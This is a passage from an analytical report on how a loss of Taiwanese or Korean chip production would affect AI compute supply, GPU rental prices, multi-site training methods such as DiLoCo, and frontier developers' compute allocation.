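Losing TSMC's engineers would probably matter more than losing its buildings. According to the forum post, much of the company's advantage reportedly lies in knowledge that a small number of people hold. If those people could work in Arizona or Japan, the first large new fabs might open within two to three years, and world output might return to its mid-2026 level in about five. If they were dead, trapped or unwilling to leave, Cancian's estimate of a decade would be a better guess. Both figures are rough judgements based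 on building times and tool supply.

Over periods that long, the surviving stock is a better measure than the gap to trend, and it depends heavily on attrition. With no new accelerators and 4% annual attrition, the mid-2026 stock of 33 million H100e would shrink to 27 million after five years and 18 million after 15. At 12% attrition, it would shrink to 17 million after five years and 5 million after 15.

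### A shock in South Korea

A disaster in South Korea would stop SK Hynix and Samsung from making HBM, but TSMC would keep making processor dies. If the two companies supply 80% of the world's HBM and produce none for a year, accelerator output would fall to 20% of normal. Compute would fall to about 50% of trend by the end of the year, compared with 37% after the loss of Taiwan.

If designers also cut the memory in each accelerator by a third, output would be 30% of normal and compute would reach 56% of trend. Designers could not make a comparable saving if the processor dies were missing.

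Unpackaged dies would pile up in Taiwan during the year and could be used once memory production recovered. But packaging lines were nearly full before the shock, so they could only slowly turn the backlog into accelerators. TSMC might instead use the N3 wafers for phone and PC chips in the meantime, though those products also need Korean memory.

A war over Taiwan could cut off South Korean memory as well as Taiwanese chips. Bloomberg Economics estimates that South Korea would lose 23% of its GDP in such a war, partly because of disrupted shipping. The loss of memory would limit accelerator production only later, if dies made in Arizona could be packaged but HBM was still short.

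## Market data: accelerator prices and cloud rental rates in a shortage

If a cutoff left the world with a third of the expected compute, accelerator rents would rise, but the scenario studies don't estimate by how much. The closest comparison is the rental market for Nvidia's chips, which went from shortage to surplus and back between 2023 and 2026. That market is an imperfect guide to a cutoff because the shortages came mostly from rising demand. The stock of accelerators kept growing fast throughout, and buyers could expect more chips within months.

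### Four years of H100 rents

The H100 has the longest price record. The table shows rents in dollars per GPU-hour from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, and the composite blends prices from many kinds of provider.

| Period | Composite | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | 2.70–3.40 |
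| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 |

The 2023 shortage ended as deliveries grew and new cloud companies opened. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, counted more than 300 new providers. By October 2025 a one-year H100 contract cost a little over half what it had in early 2023, and most observers expected H100 rental prices to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived.

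The one-year rental price of an H100 rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The neocloud CoreWeave then raised prices by about 25% across its GPU types in July, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). On 21 November, the H100 index on Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* page was $3.10. The company's index had fallen from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, so the rent for this ageing chip had returned to about its level of two years earlier.

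The latest reports, from late November and early December 2026, are mixed. H100 and H200 rents were still rising in the week to 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a "sudden overhang of supply", and Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, wrote that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rents from $15.50 an hour to about $11 and that Anthropic was handing back chips. Parekh thinks new curbs on Chinese companies' use of rented chips could free up more chips. TSMC had said in October that it couldn't meet demand, so factories can be short of chips while machines in data centres go unrented.

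### How much of the 2026 rise came from supply?

Rents rose mainly because demand grew. At the growth rate used in the stock and flow calculations, the world's compute would have increased by nearly 50% between October and March, which would have lowered rents if demand had stayed the same. SemiAnalysis attributes the extra demand to AI agents (especially Anthropic's Claude Code), image and video generation, open models, and newly funded companies looking for GPUs. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in a single quarter.

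Reduced supply made the shortage worse. Contract prices for server memory were on course to reach about five times their level a year earlier, and server makers raised the prices of AI systems by more than their own costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned deployments because the expected returns had shrunk. AI laboratories also renewed their leases on older H100 and H200 clusters, so those chips did not return to the market. Nobody has published how many server purchases buyers postponed, so it is impossible to say how much of the 38% came from reduced supply.

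Supply mattered more in China. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* cites a Financial Times report that Chinese smugglers' prices for export-controlled Nvidia chips more than doubled between January and June 2026. But Chinese demand was also growing, and smugglers' prices include the risk of getting caught, so even this case doesn't isolate the effect of supply.

### Why the indices disagree

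An H100 had at least five different prices in the autumn of 2026:

| Measure | Date | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Completed rentals at neoclouds | 16 October | 2.74 |
| Advertised on-demand rates, median | 12–18 October | 3.53 |
| Posted reserved rates, median | 2 November | 3.26 |
| Posted on-demand rates, median | November | 3.92 |
| Silicon Data index | 21 November | 3.10 |

The October pair comes from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Advertised rates were 29% above what customers were paying, though the two samples cover different providers and dates. The posted medians come from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026), which takes a median for each provider and then a median across providers. A posted price can stay on a website when the provider has nothing left to rent. Prices for the same chip also vary widely between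 providers. On 5 November an H200 cost $2.09 an hour at Beam and $13.78 at Microsoft Azure, partly because the surrounding machines and services differ. An index can therefore move when its mix of providers changes, even if no provider changes its prices.

Transaction indices avoid that problem. Ornn builds its index only from completed deals, and the exchange operator Intercontinental Exchange plans to launch futures contracts based on it (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). But a transaction index has little data to draw on when capacity has sold out and few deals take place.

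SemiAnalysis bases its one-year contract price on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, which it checks against actual deals. The survey covers private contracts, where most of the money is, but it relies on what participants choose to report, and SemiAnalysis, which arranges some of the deals, has a business interest in the market. Its composite index combines survey answers with prices collected online and gives the big clouds extra weight. Between October and March, the composite fell slightly while one-year contract prices rose 38%, probably because the big clouds' posted rates hardly moved.

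Some indices might also fail during a real supply shock. To remove errors, CF Benchmarks' draft rulebook, *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), drops any provider whose average price moves more than 33% from its last accepted value, and readmits it only when its price is within 30% of the remaining providers' median. But if 11 of the 15 providers doubled their prices in the same hour, only four would be left, one fewer than the minimum, and the index would keep republishing its old value. SemiAnalysis also rejects implausible price jumps. After a supply cutoff, it would be better to ask recent buyers what they paid than to rely on an automated index.

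### The layers of the rental market

Spot capacity is normally the cheapest because the provider can take it back at short notice. Sarı compared spot and on-demand rates at the same provider and found that in November 2026 spot cost about 46% less for the group of chips that includes the H100. The discount can disappear in a shortage. In March, for example, customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for spot B200s at Amazon.

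On-demand customers pay a posted price and can start and stop when they like. Other customers sign contracts of three months to three years. SemiAnalysis considers the one-year contract the most sensitive sign of a tightening market, because large buyers turn to it when their own clusters are full. In the largest deals, called offtakes, an AI laboratory commits to a whole cluster for four or five years, often 50 megawatts or more. Fifty megawatts can power about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300s.

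That ratio makes it possible to turn the contract prices that Cape Fear Advisors collected from company disclosures into approximate hourly rents:

- For three to six months, CoreWeave charged about $40 million per megawatt-year, or $9.50 per GPU-hour.
- For three years, the cloud company IREN charged more than $20 million, or $4.80.
- For five years, the contracts came to between $9.7 million and $18.7 million, or $2.30 to $4.40.

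The contracts date from different months and cover different chips, and the companies don't all define a megawatt the same way, so part of the gap is unrelated to contract length. Longer contracts aren't always cheaper. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some buyers were paying more than the current on-demand rate to secure future supply.

### On-demand capacity sells out before it gets dearer

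The on-demand price range in SemiAnalysis's price history stayed at $2.20–3.00 from October to January, and in February there were no GPUs left to rent. The range didn't move as supply ran out because providers set a rate, keep it for months, and let the number of rented GPUs vary.

Suppose a provider has 1,000 GPUs at $2.50 an hour and customers are renting 700. If demand rises 40%, customers rent 980 and the price is still $2.50. If demand rises another 20%, customers want 1,176, so the provider turns away requests for 176 GPUs and may still charge $2.50. The provider raises the price only when it is confident of staying full at a higher rate, usually in one jump. Meanwhile, customers who have GPUs keep them even when the GPUs are idle, because they might not get them back.

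Availability is therefore a better early warning than price. By Sarı's count, providers marked 30% of H100 listings as available in November, compared with 15% of B200 listings and 10% of B300 listings. These figures are rough because many listings don't give a stock status and a listing can represent one GPU or thousands.

### Projecting rents after a cutoff

The price elasticity of demand, *e*, is roughly the percentage by which buyers cut their use when the price rises by 1%. If *e* is the same at every price, the quantity that buyers want is proportional to price to the power of −*e*. Let *s* be the compute available after a shock as a share of what buyers would have used at the old price. Then rents have to rise until demand shrinks to that share:

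new price ÷ old price = *s* to the power of (−1 ÷ *e*)

This assumes that, without the shock, demand and supply would have grown together and left rents unchanged. The table uses the earlier calculations of supply as a share of its trend: 61% after six months without deliveries, 35% after a year with 9% attrition, and 14% after two years with 4% attrition.

| Compute against trend | *e* = 2 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 |
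|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 35% | 1.7 times | 2.9 times | 8.2 times |
| 14% | 2.7 times | 7.1 times | 51 times |

Starting from $3.10 an hour, an H100 would rent for about $5 after a year if *e* were 2, $9 if it were 1, and $25 if it were 0.5.

Contract prices would jump at once, because everyone would expect rents to climb. If rents climbed smoothly to 2.9 times the old level over the year, they would average about 1.8 times that level, which is roughly what a customer signing a one-year contract on the first day should expect to pay.

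### What is known about the elasticity

SemiAnalysis calls demand for AI compute "relatively inelastic (for now)", meaning that it falls very little as rental prices rise. It reasons that if AI tools return five to ten times their cost, rental prices can rise a lot before customers cut back. But that is an average return. How much demand falls depends on how many users barely break even, which the average doesn't show.

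*State of AI* (2026), which analysed 100 trillion tokens of use on the model marketplace OpenRouter, also found demand inelastic overall. Businesses paid for expensive models for critical tasks, while hobbyists favoured cheap ones. But expensive models are usually better, so heavy use of them may reflect quality more than indifference to price. *State of AI* also reports some evidence that people used far more tokens when models became very cheap.

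*The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) takes the opposite view, that *e* is above 1 for AI inference because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. The paper bases this on theory rather than measurement. If it is right, lower prices would raise total spending, other things being equal. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices plunged and use surged in 2026, but spending growth slowed sharply. That looks more like inelastic demand, but much else changed too, including that companies learned to get their work done with cheaper models.

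The rise in H100 rents can't determine *e* either. If compute grew 49% in five months while rents rose 38%, demand at a constant price must have grown by a factor of 2.1 with *e* = 1, or 1.75 with *e* = 0.5. Both are plausible, and the price data can't distinguish between them.

Most of this evidence is about tokens, and demand for compute could be less elastic. For example, if compute made up 60% of the price of a token, doubling the rent for compute would raise the token price by 60%, and users would cut back less than if the token price had doubled. Demand becomes more elastic over several months, since companies have time to switch to smaller models or write more efficient software.

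An *e* of 0.5 probably can't hold throughout a year-long cutoff. At $25 an hour, a year's use of the surviving 30 million H100e would be worth $6.6 trillion, around 6% of gross world product. At $9 an hour it would be worth $2.4 trillion, which is more believable. Demand might well be inelastic for the first doubling of rents and become elastic as budgets run out, so the 8-fold and 51-fold figures are better read as signs of the formula's limits than as forecasts.

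### What could break the formula

Hoarding would raise prices further. If owners kept an extra 10% of the stock idle in case they needed it later, the available share would fall from 35% to 31.5%, and the price multiple would rise from 2.9 to 3.2 at *e* = 1 and from 8.2 to 10 at *e* = 0.5. Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say that AI startups committed to more servers than they needed. The startups rented out their surplus once the panic had passed, but after a cutoff, owners would have good reason to hold on to theirs for longer.

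Fixed contracts would leave most customers' bills unchanged at first. If 80% of compute were under contract at old rates and the other 20% rented for 2.9 times as much, the average price would rise to about 1.4 times the old rate. The market price would still be 2.9 times the old rate if contract holders could sublet what they didn't need, as some did in early 2026. If their contracts forbade subletting, they would keep running low-value work while customers with urgent work bid up the price of the few GPUs left on the market.

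A price cap would keep the posted rate down and replace the increase with waiting lists, side payments or government allocation.

A recession would limit the rise in rents by reducing demand for compute. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war over Taiwan would cut world output by nearly a tenth, and AI companies depend on investors who might stop funding their growth. If demand at the old price were 30% lower than expected, a supply of 35% of trend would meet half of it instead of about a third. Rents would then double if the price elasticity of demand (*e*) were 1 and quadruple if it were 0.5.

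### Buying accelerators, new and used

Purchase prices are even harder to observe than rents. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* gives median asking prices for complete eight-GPU servers. Per GPU, these come to $68,035 for a new B300, $40,555 for a new H100 and $30,750 for a refurbished H100. Asking prices for the same kind of system differ by a factor of about 1.7, and it is unknown how far below them the final sale prices are.

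A used H100 still sells for three-quarters of the price of a new one. Rented full-time at $3.10 an hour, it would earn back its $30,750 price in about 14 months, before electricity and other running costs. At $9 an hour it would take less than five months, so owners would ask much more for their chips. In a cutoff, resale prices could rise by a larger multiple than rents, because the expectation of faster chips next year normally helps hold resale prices down, and a cutoff would weaken that expectation. High rents would also keep old chips in service longer.

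A shortage can also widen the premium for newer chips. According to Tunguz, a B200 rented for $0.28 an hour more than an H200 in November 2025, when supply was plentiful, and $1.80 more by the spring of 2026. Buyers in the shortage evidently didn't treat all compute as interchangeable.

### Who is priced out first

*AI Token Futures Market* (2026) divides buyers into four groups by how strongly they react to price. From most to least reactive, they are independent developers and small teams, consumer chatbots, business software with AI built in, and systems that need constant answers, such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. As the last two groups grow, overall demand becomes less elastic, so the same loss of supply causes a larger price swing. The grouping is plausible, but it is based on reasoning about each kind of use rather than on measured purchases.

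Small renters would also face limits other than price. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out, and some of the largest neoclouds no longer rented single servers. Providers could also demand longer contracts and more money in advance. IREN's recent customers prepaid 45–55% of the cost of the GPUs, while Microsoft prepaid about a third. A startup willing to pay the market rent might still not get a machine because it couldn't raise the deposit.

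Large buyers with long contracts are much safer, but some of those contracts can be ended early. Cape Fear Advisors found that SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google run to 2029 at about $5.27 and $11.46 per GPU-hour, respectively, but that either side can leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period. That clause was useful to the customers in the soft market of late 2026, but after a cutoff it would let SpaceX charge them the new price within three months.

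## Training experiments: combining existing accelerators into larger runs

A developer that wants to train a larger model after a cutoff has to get many accelerators working together, as well as rent them. In mid-2026 the world had about 33 million H100e, but the largest data centre held about 1.1 million, or 3%. The developer could truck accelerators to one site or link existing sites by fibre. For a company with good fibre between its sites, linking them would probably waste much less compute than moving the accelerators.

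### How much one site can hold

Epoch AI gives these estimates for the five largest sites in November 2026. IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling.

| Site | Owner | H100e | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
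| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) bases its numbers partly on satellite pictures of cooling equipment. It states that its power figures are accurate to within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time.

Several developers can share one site, as Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI do at Colossus 2, so the simplest way to get a larger training run is to give one developer the whole site. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, but projected that one in Cedar Rapids would reach 3.5 million H100e in November 2027. After a cutoff in chip supply, a site like that might have power and buildings but few chips.

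### Moving the chips

Transporting the accelerators is the easy part of combining them. A million H100e is about 400,000 B300s. If each weighs 20 kilograms, as assumed for air freight, they would total 8,000 tonnes and fill 400 trucks carrying 20 tonnes each.

Finding enough electricity is harder. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, American grid operators take over 55 months to process connection requests above 200 megawatts. SpaceXAI avoided the wait at Colossus 2 by installing gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) traces the site from land clearing in February 2025 to 278,000 H100e that October and 1.1 million in June 2026, with chillers, fans and batteries added along the way. Reaching that size took 16 months, even though SpaceXAI builds unusually fast and started next to an existing building.

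Half-finished sites would be quicker to fill, but older chips need more power for the same work. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) lists the original Colossus at 300 megawatts for 200,000 H100-generation chips, or 1.5 kilowatts each. Colossus 2 needs about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent (H100e) if cooling and other overheads add 40% to its IT power. If the original's 1.5 kilowatts also includes cooling, a site with Colossus 2's electricity could run only about 1.2 million H100s.

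The racks are another obstacle. Epoch AI's power budget implies almost 200 kilowatts for each of Nvidia's 72-GPU NVL72 racks, compared with 12 for a server of eight H100s. A hall built for air-cooled servers would need new power lines and liquid cooling to house these racks. Lockwood reports in *Multicluster training* that Google wired its TPUv4 chips in groups of 4,096 around a shared optical switch. Owners would therefore have to move whole racks or groups, along with their switches and cables. Even in the same building, H100 servers and NVL72 racks would remain separate blocks with slower links between them. New switches to connect the blocks could also be scarce, because their chips come from advanced foundries too.

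Chips also sit idle while they are being moved. Suppose a developer has two sites with 500,000 H100e each and moves one into the other. If the moved half is idle for 60 days, the developer loses 30 million H100e-days. If linking the sites instead would have slowed all million H100e by 4%, roughly what Nvidia found in the experiment below, the move would recover the lost compute only after 750 days of continuous training. If linking would have wasted a third of the compute, it would take 90 days. Moving therefore makes sense mainly for small, badly connected sites, or for chips that have lost their power supply.

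### Why distance slows ordinary training

Most large training runs use data parallelism, in which several copies of the model train on different data. Between sites it works like this:

1. Each site holds a full copy of the model and takes a share of a batch of training data.
2. It calculates a gradient, which is a number for every parameter showing how to change it to reduce the model's errors.
3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
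4. Every site applies the same average, so the copies stay identical, and the next batch begins.

Sites can't start step 4 until the exchange is finished, and they repeat the exchange for every batch. Signals in fibre take about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so even 4,800 kilometres adds only 24 milliseconds. The amount of data is a bigger problem. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient of a trillion-parameter model is 16 trillion bits, which take 53 minutes to send over a link of 5 gigabits per second. If a training step takes 5 seconds, the accelerators would be idle almost all the time. To finish the exchange in 5 seconds, the link would have to carry 3.2 terabits per second.

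Large companies can build such links. Epoch AI modelled a 10-gigawatt run at 23 American sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. The hypothetical model had 72 trillion parameters, so each link had to carry 6,000 terabits per second. Each exchange would then take 220 milliseconds, and together the exchanges would lengthen the run by at most 5%. If switches and optical parts were still available, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites an analysis suggesting that large cloud companies could also use "dark fibre", the unused cable already laid across the United States.

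Nvidia tested the method with a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, half in Chicago and half about 1,000 kilometres away in Virginia. Training ran at over 96% of its single-site speed. The GPUs first combined gradients within each site, then exchanged the results between sites while other work continued. When Nvidia split individual calculations between chips, it kept those chips at the same site, because they communicate too often for the delay between sites to be practical. Nvidia didn't publish the bandwidth between the sites.

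AI companies already train models across sites. Google trained its first Gemini models in several data centres, and OpenAI confirmed that it used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5, according to Lockwood. Microsoft's network between its AI data centres has a capacity of up to 400 terabits per second. If 1% of that were available between two sites, it would be enough for the trillion-parameter example. None of these companies has published how much efficiency it lost, so Nvidia's test is better evidence despite its small size.

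### Training apart and merging later

Developers without such links can exchange data less often. DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is the best-known method:

1. Every site starts from the same model.
2. Each site trains its copy for *H* steps on its own data, without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved, and the system averages those movements.
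4. A second optimiser uses the average to update the shared model, building up momentum from earlier rounds.
5. The sites receive the updated model and start again.

In symbols, with *M* sites, the average movement is

Δ = (1 ÷ *M*) × sum over all sites of (old shared parameters − the site's new parameters)

With *H* = 100, the trillion-parameter model would need 32 gigabits per second instead of 3.2 terabits, if the exchange overlaps with training. Sending 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 would cut the requirement to 8 gigabits per second.

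However, the copies drift apart between merges, so the merged model can be worse than one trained the ordinary way. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes the method as reducing communication but lowering the quality of the combined update. The quality loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training across eight sites instead of one is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. Extending that trend gives a factor of about 1.15 for two sites and 6 for 10,000.

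Google's newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also lets sites train without waiting for each other (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, 2026). It divides the model into 24 fragments, and a central program running on ordinary processors merges one fragment at each step. The program can proceed with updates from a single site, but it waits briefly for others if there is time, and it gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that fails can rejoin later.

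*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2–5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods could have on such links. In a simulation of eight data centres, its method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for ordinary training.

The table compares the main results. Only the first two rows are experiments between known distant sites with a direct comparison of speed.

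| Run | Parameters | Sites and links | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, exchange at every step | 340 billion | 2 sites, 1,000 km apart | Under 4% of speed |
| Douillard, Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | 4 regions, 2–5 gigabits per second | None stated for this run |
| Decoupled DiLoCo paper | 5 billion | 8 separate groups of chips | Text score of 69.8 instead of 70.1 |
| INTELLECT-1, DiLoCo | 10 billion | Contributors over the internet | 7 minutes of synchronising after every 38 of training |
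| Epoch AI, calculation only | 72 trillion | 23 sites, 6,000 terabits per second | At most 5% more time |

The small loss at 5 billion parameters suggests that the factor of 1.5 may be too pessimistic. When the Google team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on about five times as much data, its text score rose by about 6 points. At that rate, losing a third of the compute would lower the score by about 1.5 points, but the measured difference is 0.3, within the usual variation between runs. A penalty of 1.1 could produce a difference that small, but 1.5 probably couldn't. In the paper's experiments, the method also compares better with ordinary training as models get larger.

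Merging less often can also reduce the training time lost to hardware failures. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each had one interruption a year. Ordinary training that could drop failed groups of chips did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for eight decoupled groups. Meta's recent record was closer to one interruption per GPU every ten years. At that rate, a million chips would have fewer interruptions in total than the 150,000 chips in the smallest simulation, where ordinary training did useful work 88% of the time and decoupled training 98%. The advantage of decoupling would grow after a cutoff if ageing chips and missing spare parts made interruptions more common.

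### Mixing generations and borrowing chips

After a cutoff, a developer would have to combine chips of several ages. Ordinary data parallelism can do this by giving slower sites a smaller share of each batch, but every site still waits for the last one to finish.

Douillard and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two kinds of TPU, with four groups of each. The slowest group was already 18% behind the fastest before the team added another 10% of variation. When the system waited for all eight groups, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When it never waited, this share rose to 100%, but the average vision score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short wait kept the chips fully busy and raised the score to 37.0.

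An 18% gap is small compared with the gaps between Nvidia's generations. A B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, and a Rubin is almost nine times as fast. Developers could compensate by putting more of the old chips in a group. Memory wouldn't prevent this at a large site. If training takes 16 bytes per parameter for the model and its optimiser, a trillion-parameter model fits in 200 H100s, with some more needed for intermediate results. Combining Nvidia GPUs with TPUs or Amazon's Trainium would be harder, and the TPU experiment didn't test it. Each needs different low-level software, and small numerical differences might cause trouble during a long run.

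After a cutoff, developers could also use chips that are idle for part of the day, such as accelerators that serve users by day and could join a training run at night. In another experiment, the same team quadrupled the number of groups for part of a run while keeping its total compute the same. Training finished in 62% of the normal time with Decoupled DiLoCo and 80% with ordinary data parallelism. When the extra chips only doubled the number of groups, ordinary data parallelism was no faster than normal, because each change in the number of groups took time and the exchanges became slower.

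Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out. In this stage of training, a model produces many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training chips update the model to favour the better ones. The accelerators producing the attempts don't exchange gradients, and can use a version of the model that is a few updates old. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, was trained this way on more than 800 machines, and producing attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model. If a frontier run had the same ratio, Colossus 2 could handle the updates for a run using 7.4 million H100e, with the 80% that produce attempts spread across the world.

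### The untested step to frontier scale

The largest completed DiLoCo-type runs are thousands of times smaller than a frontier run. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ operations. Covenant, a 72-billion-parameter model then in training, was also far below the frontier. Google simulated failures on up to 2.4 million chips, but its actual experiments used only thousands.

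*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) found that DiLoCo improves predictably with model size, which is a reason to expect it to work at larger scale. It also said that developers still lacked the software for extremely large runs. Decoupled DiLoCo provides some of that software, but nobody has published a run using it on hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

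Long runs can expose errors that short ones miss. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated four sites training a tiny network. Sending 4 bits per value raised the final error by 1.8% after 40 rounds and by 86% after 640, because the sites' copies of the network slowly drifted apart. A simple correction removed the problem, but a developer who had tested only 40 rounds wouldn't have known to apply it. Reddy also trained a 70-million-parameter language model, which tolerated just 1 bit per value early in training. Nobody has measured how many bits per value a language model needs late in training.

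Adding accelerators also helps less once batches grow past a certain size, because extra data then improves each update only slightly and doubling the chips no longer halves the training time. Epoch AI extrapolates that its 10-gigawatt run could use batches of 1.1 billion tokens, compared with the 63 million DeepSeek used for its V3 model. DiLoCo may tolerate larger batches, but at frontier scale that is also an extrapolation.

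### A million H100e for 90 days

Suppose a developer uses a million H100e, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, and the run achieves 35% of that peak:

10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations

This is more than five times the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. The developers of many newer models don't publish their compute, so larger runs may exist.

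The 35% utilization figure is a reasonable guess. Nvidia reached 51% at one site and 49% across two in its 340-billion-parameter experiment, while Epoch AI assumed 30% for its very large run. Results from newer chips leave the estimate uncertain. Nvidia reports 1,025 trillion operations per second on each GB300 while training DeepSeek-V3, which is about 41% of the chip's 16-bit peak but 21% of its 8-bit peak. That test used at most 1,024 GPUs.

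A million H100e would fit in Colossus 2 or Abilene without linking sites. If the developer had to spread them over eight sites, the penalty of 1.5 would leave the equivalent of 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations, still 3.6 times Grok 4's training compute. The table extends the calculation to larger runs and, to be cautious, applies the eight-site penalty to five sites.

| Accelerators used for 90 days | No penalty | 5% more time per step | Compute divided by 1.5 |
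|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million H100e at eight sites | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Colossus 2 alone | 4.0 × 10²⁷ | – | – |
| The five largest sites (4.85 million H100e) | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 8.8 × 10²⁷ |

All of these are below 2 × 10²⁸ operations, the level at which Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* predicted that moving data between chips would start to limit training.

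In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e. Colossus 2 and Abilene together already have that many. The five largest sites have 3.3 times as much compute as Colossus 2 alone, equal to a year of growth at the rate the single-site record has been rising. Dividing by the penalty of 1.5 leaves 2.2 times as much, or about eight months of growth.

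Linking the five largest sites could therefore make up for 8 to 12 months in which no bigger data centre opens, if progress still depends on larger training runs and someone could persuade or order the five rival owners to pool their machines. It would also take those machines away from users when accelerator rental prices were already rising.

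## Forecasting models: what a cutoff would do to frontier AI development

After a cutoff, a developer could train a larger model by linking data centres. It could also shift compute from other uses, since the final training run for a released model takes only a small part of its compute and the rest goes to experiments and serving users. How far frontier AI would fall behind depends partly on how long developers could keep shifting compute this way. It depends more on how much progress comes from better algorithms, and on whether algorithms would keep improving without new chips.

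### Where a developer's compute goes

Before a final training run, companies run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that all this costs more than the final run.

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute to serve users, a split of roughly 60 to 40. These figures come from press reports of the company's projections near the end of the year. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after using more for research the year before. These splits may have changed since. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly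 $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

No developer publishes the share of its compute that goes to final runs, but a rough estimate is possible. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). At the utilisation assumed earlier for a 90-day run, one H100e performs about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. That fleet could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than three days, so ten runs of that size would take about 8% of its yearly output.

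Suppose a developer uses 10% of its compute for final training, 40% for experiments and 50% for serving users. The table shows how much final training could grow if the developer's total compute stayed fixed. The last column compares that growth with training compute that quadruples every year.

| Moved into final training | Final training compute | Growth it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the experiments | 3 times | 10 months |
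| Half of the serving | 3.5 times | 11 months |
| Half of both | 5.5 times | 15 months |
| Everything else | 10 times | 20 months |

The bottom row describes a company with no research and no customers, so 15 months is closer to a practical limit, and a developer can do this only once.

A developer that takes compute from users loses revenue. Anthropic earned $4.5 billion in 2025, or about $1.67 for every dollar it spent on serving. If it had halved its service at the same prices, it would have freed $1.35 billion of compute and lost $2.25 billion of revenue. The loss might be smaller after a cutoff, because demand for tokens was already outgrowing supply when Sevilla studied it. If every developer halved its service and the price elasticity of demand was 1, prices would double and revenue would stay the same. A developer that cut its service alone would probably lose customers to its rivals.

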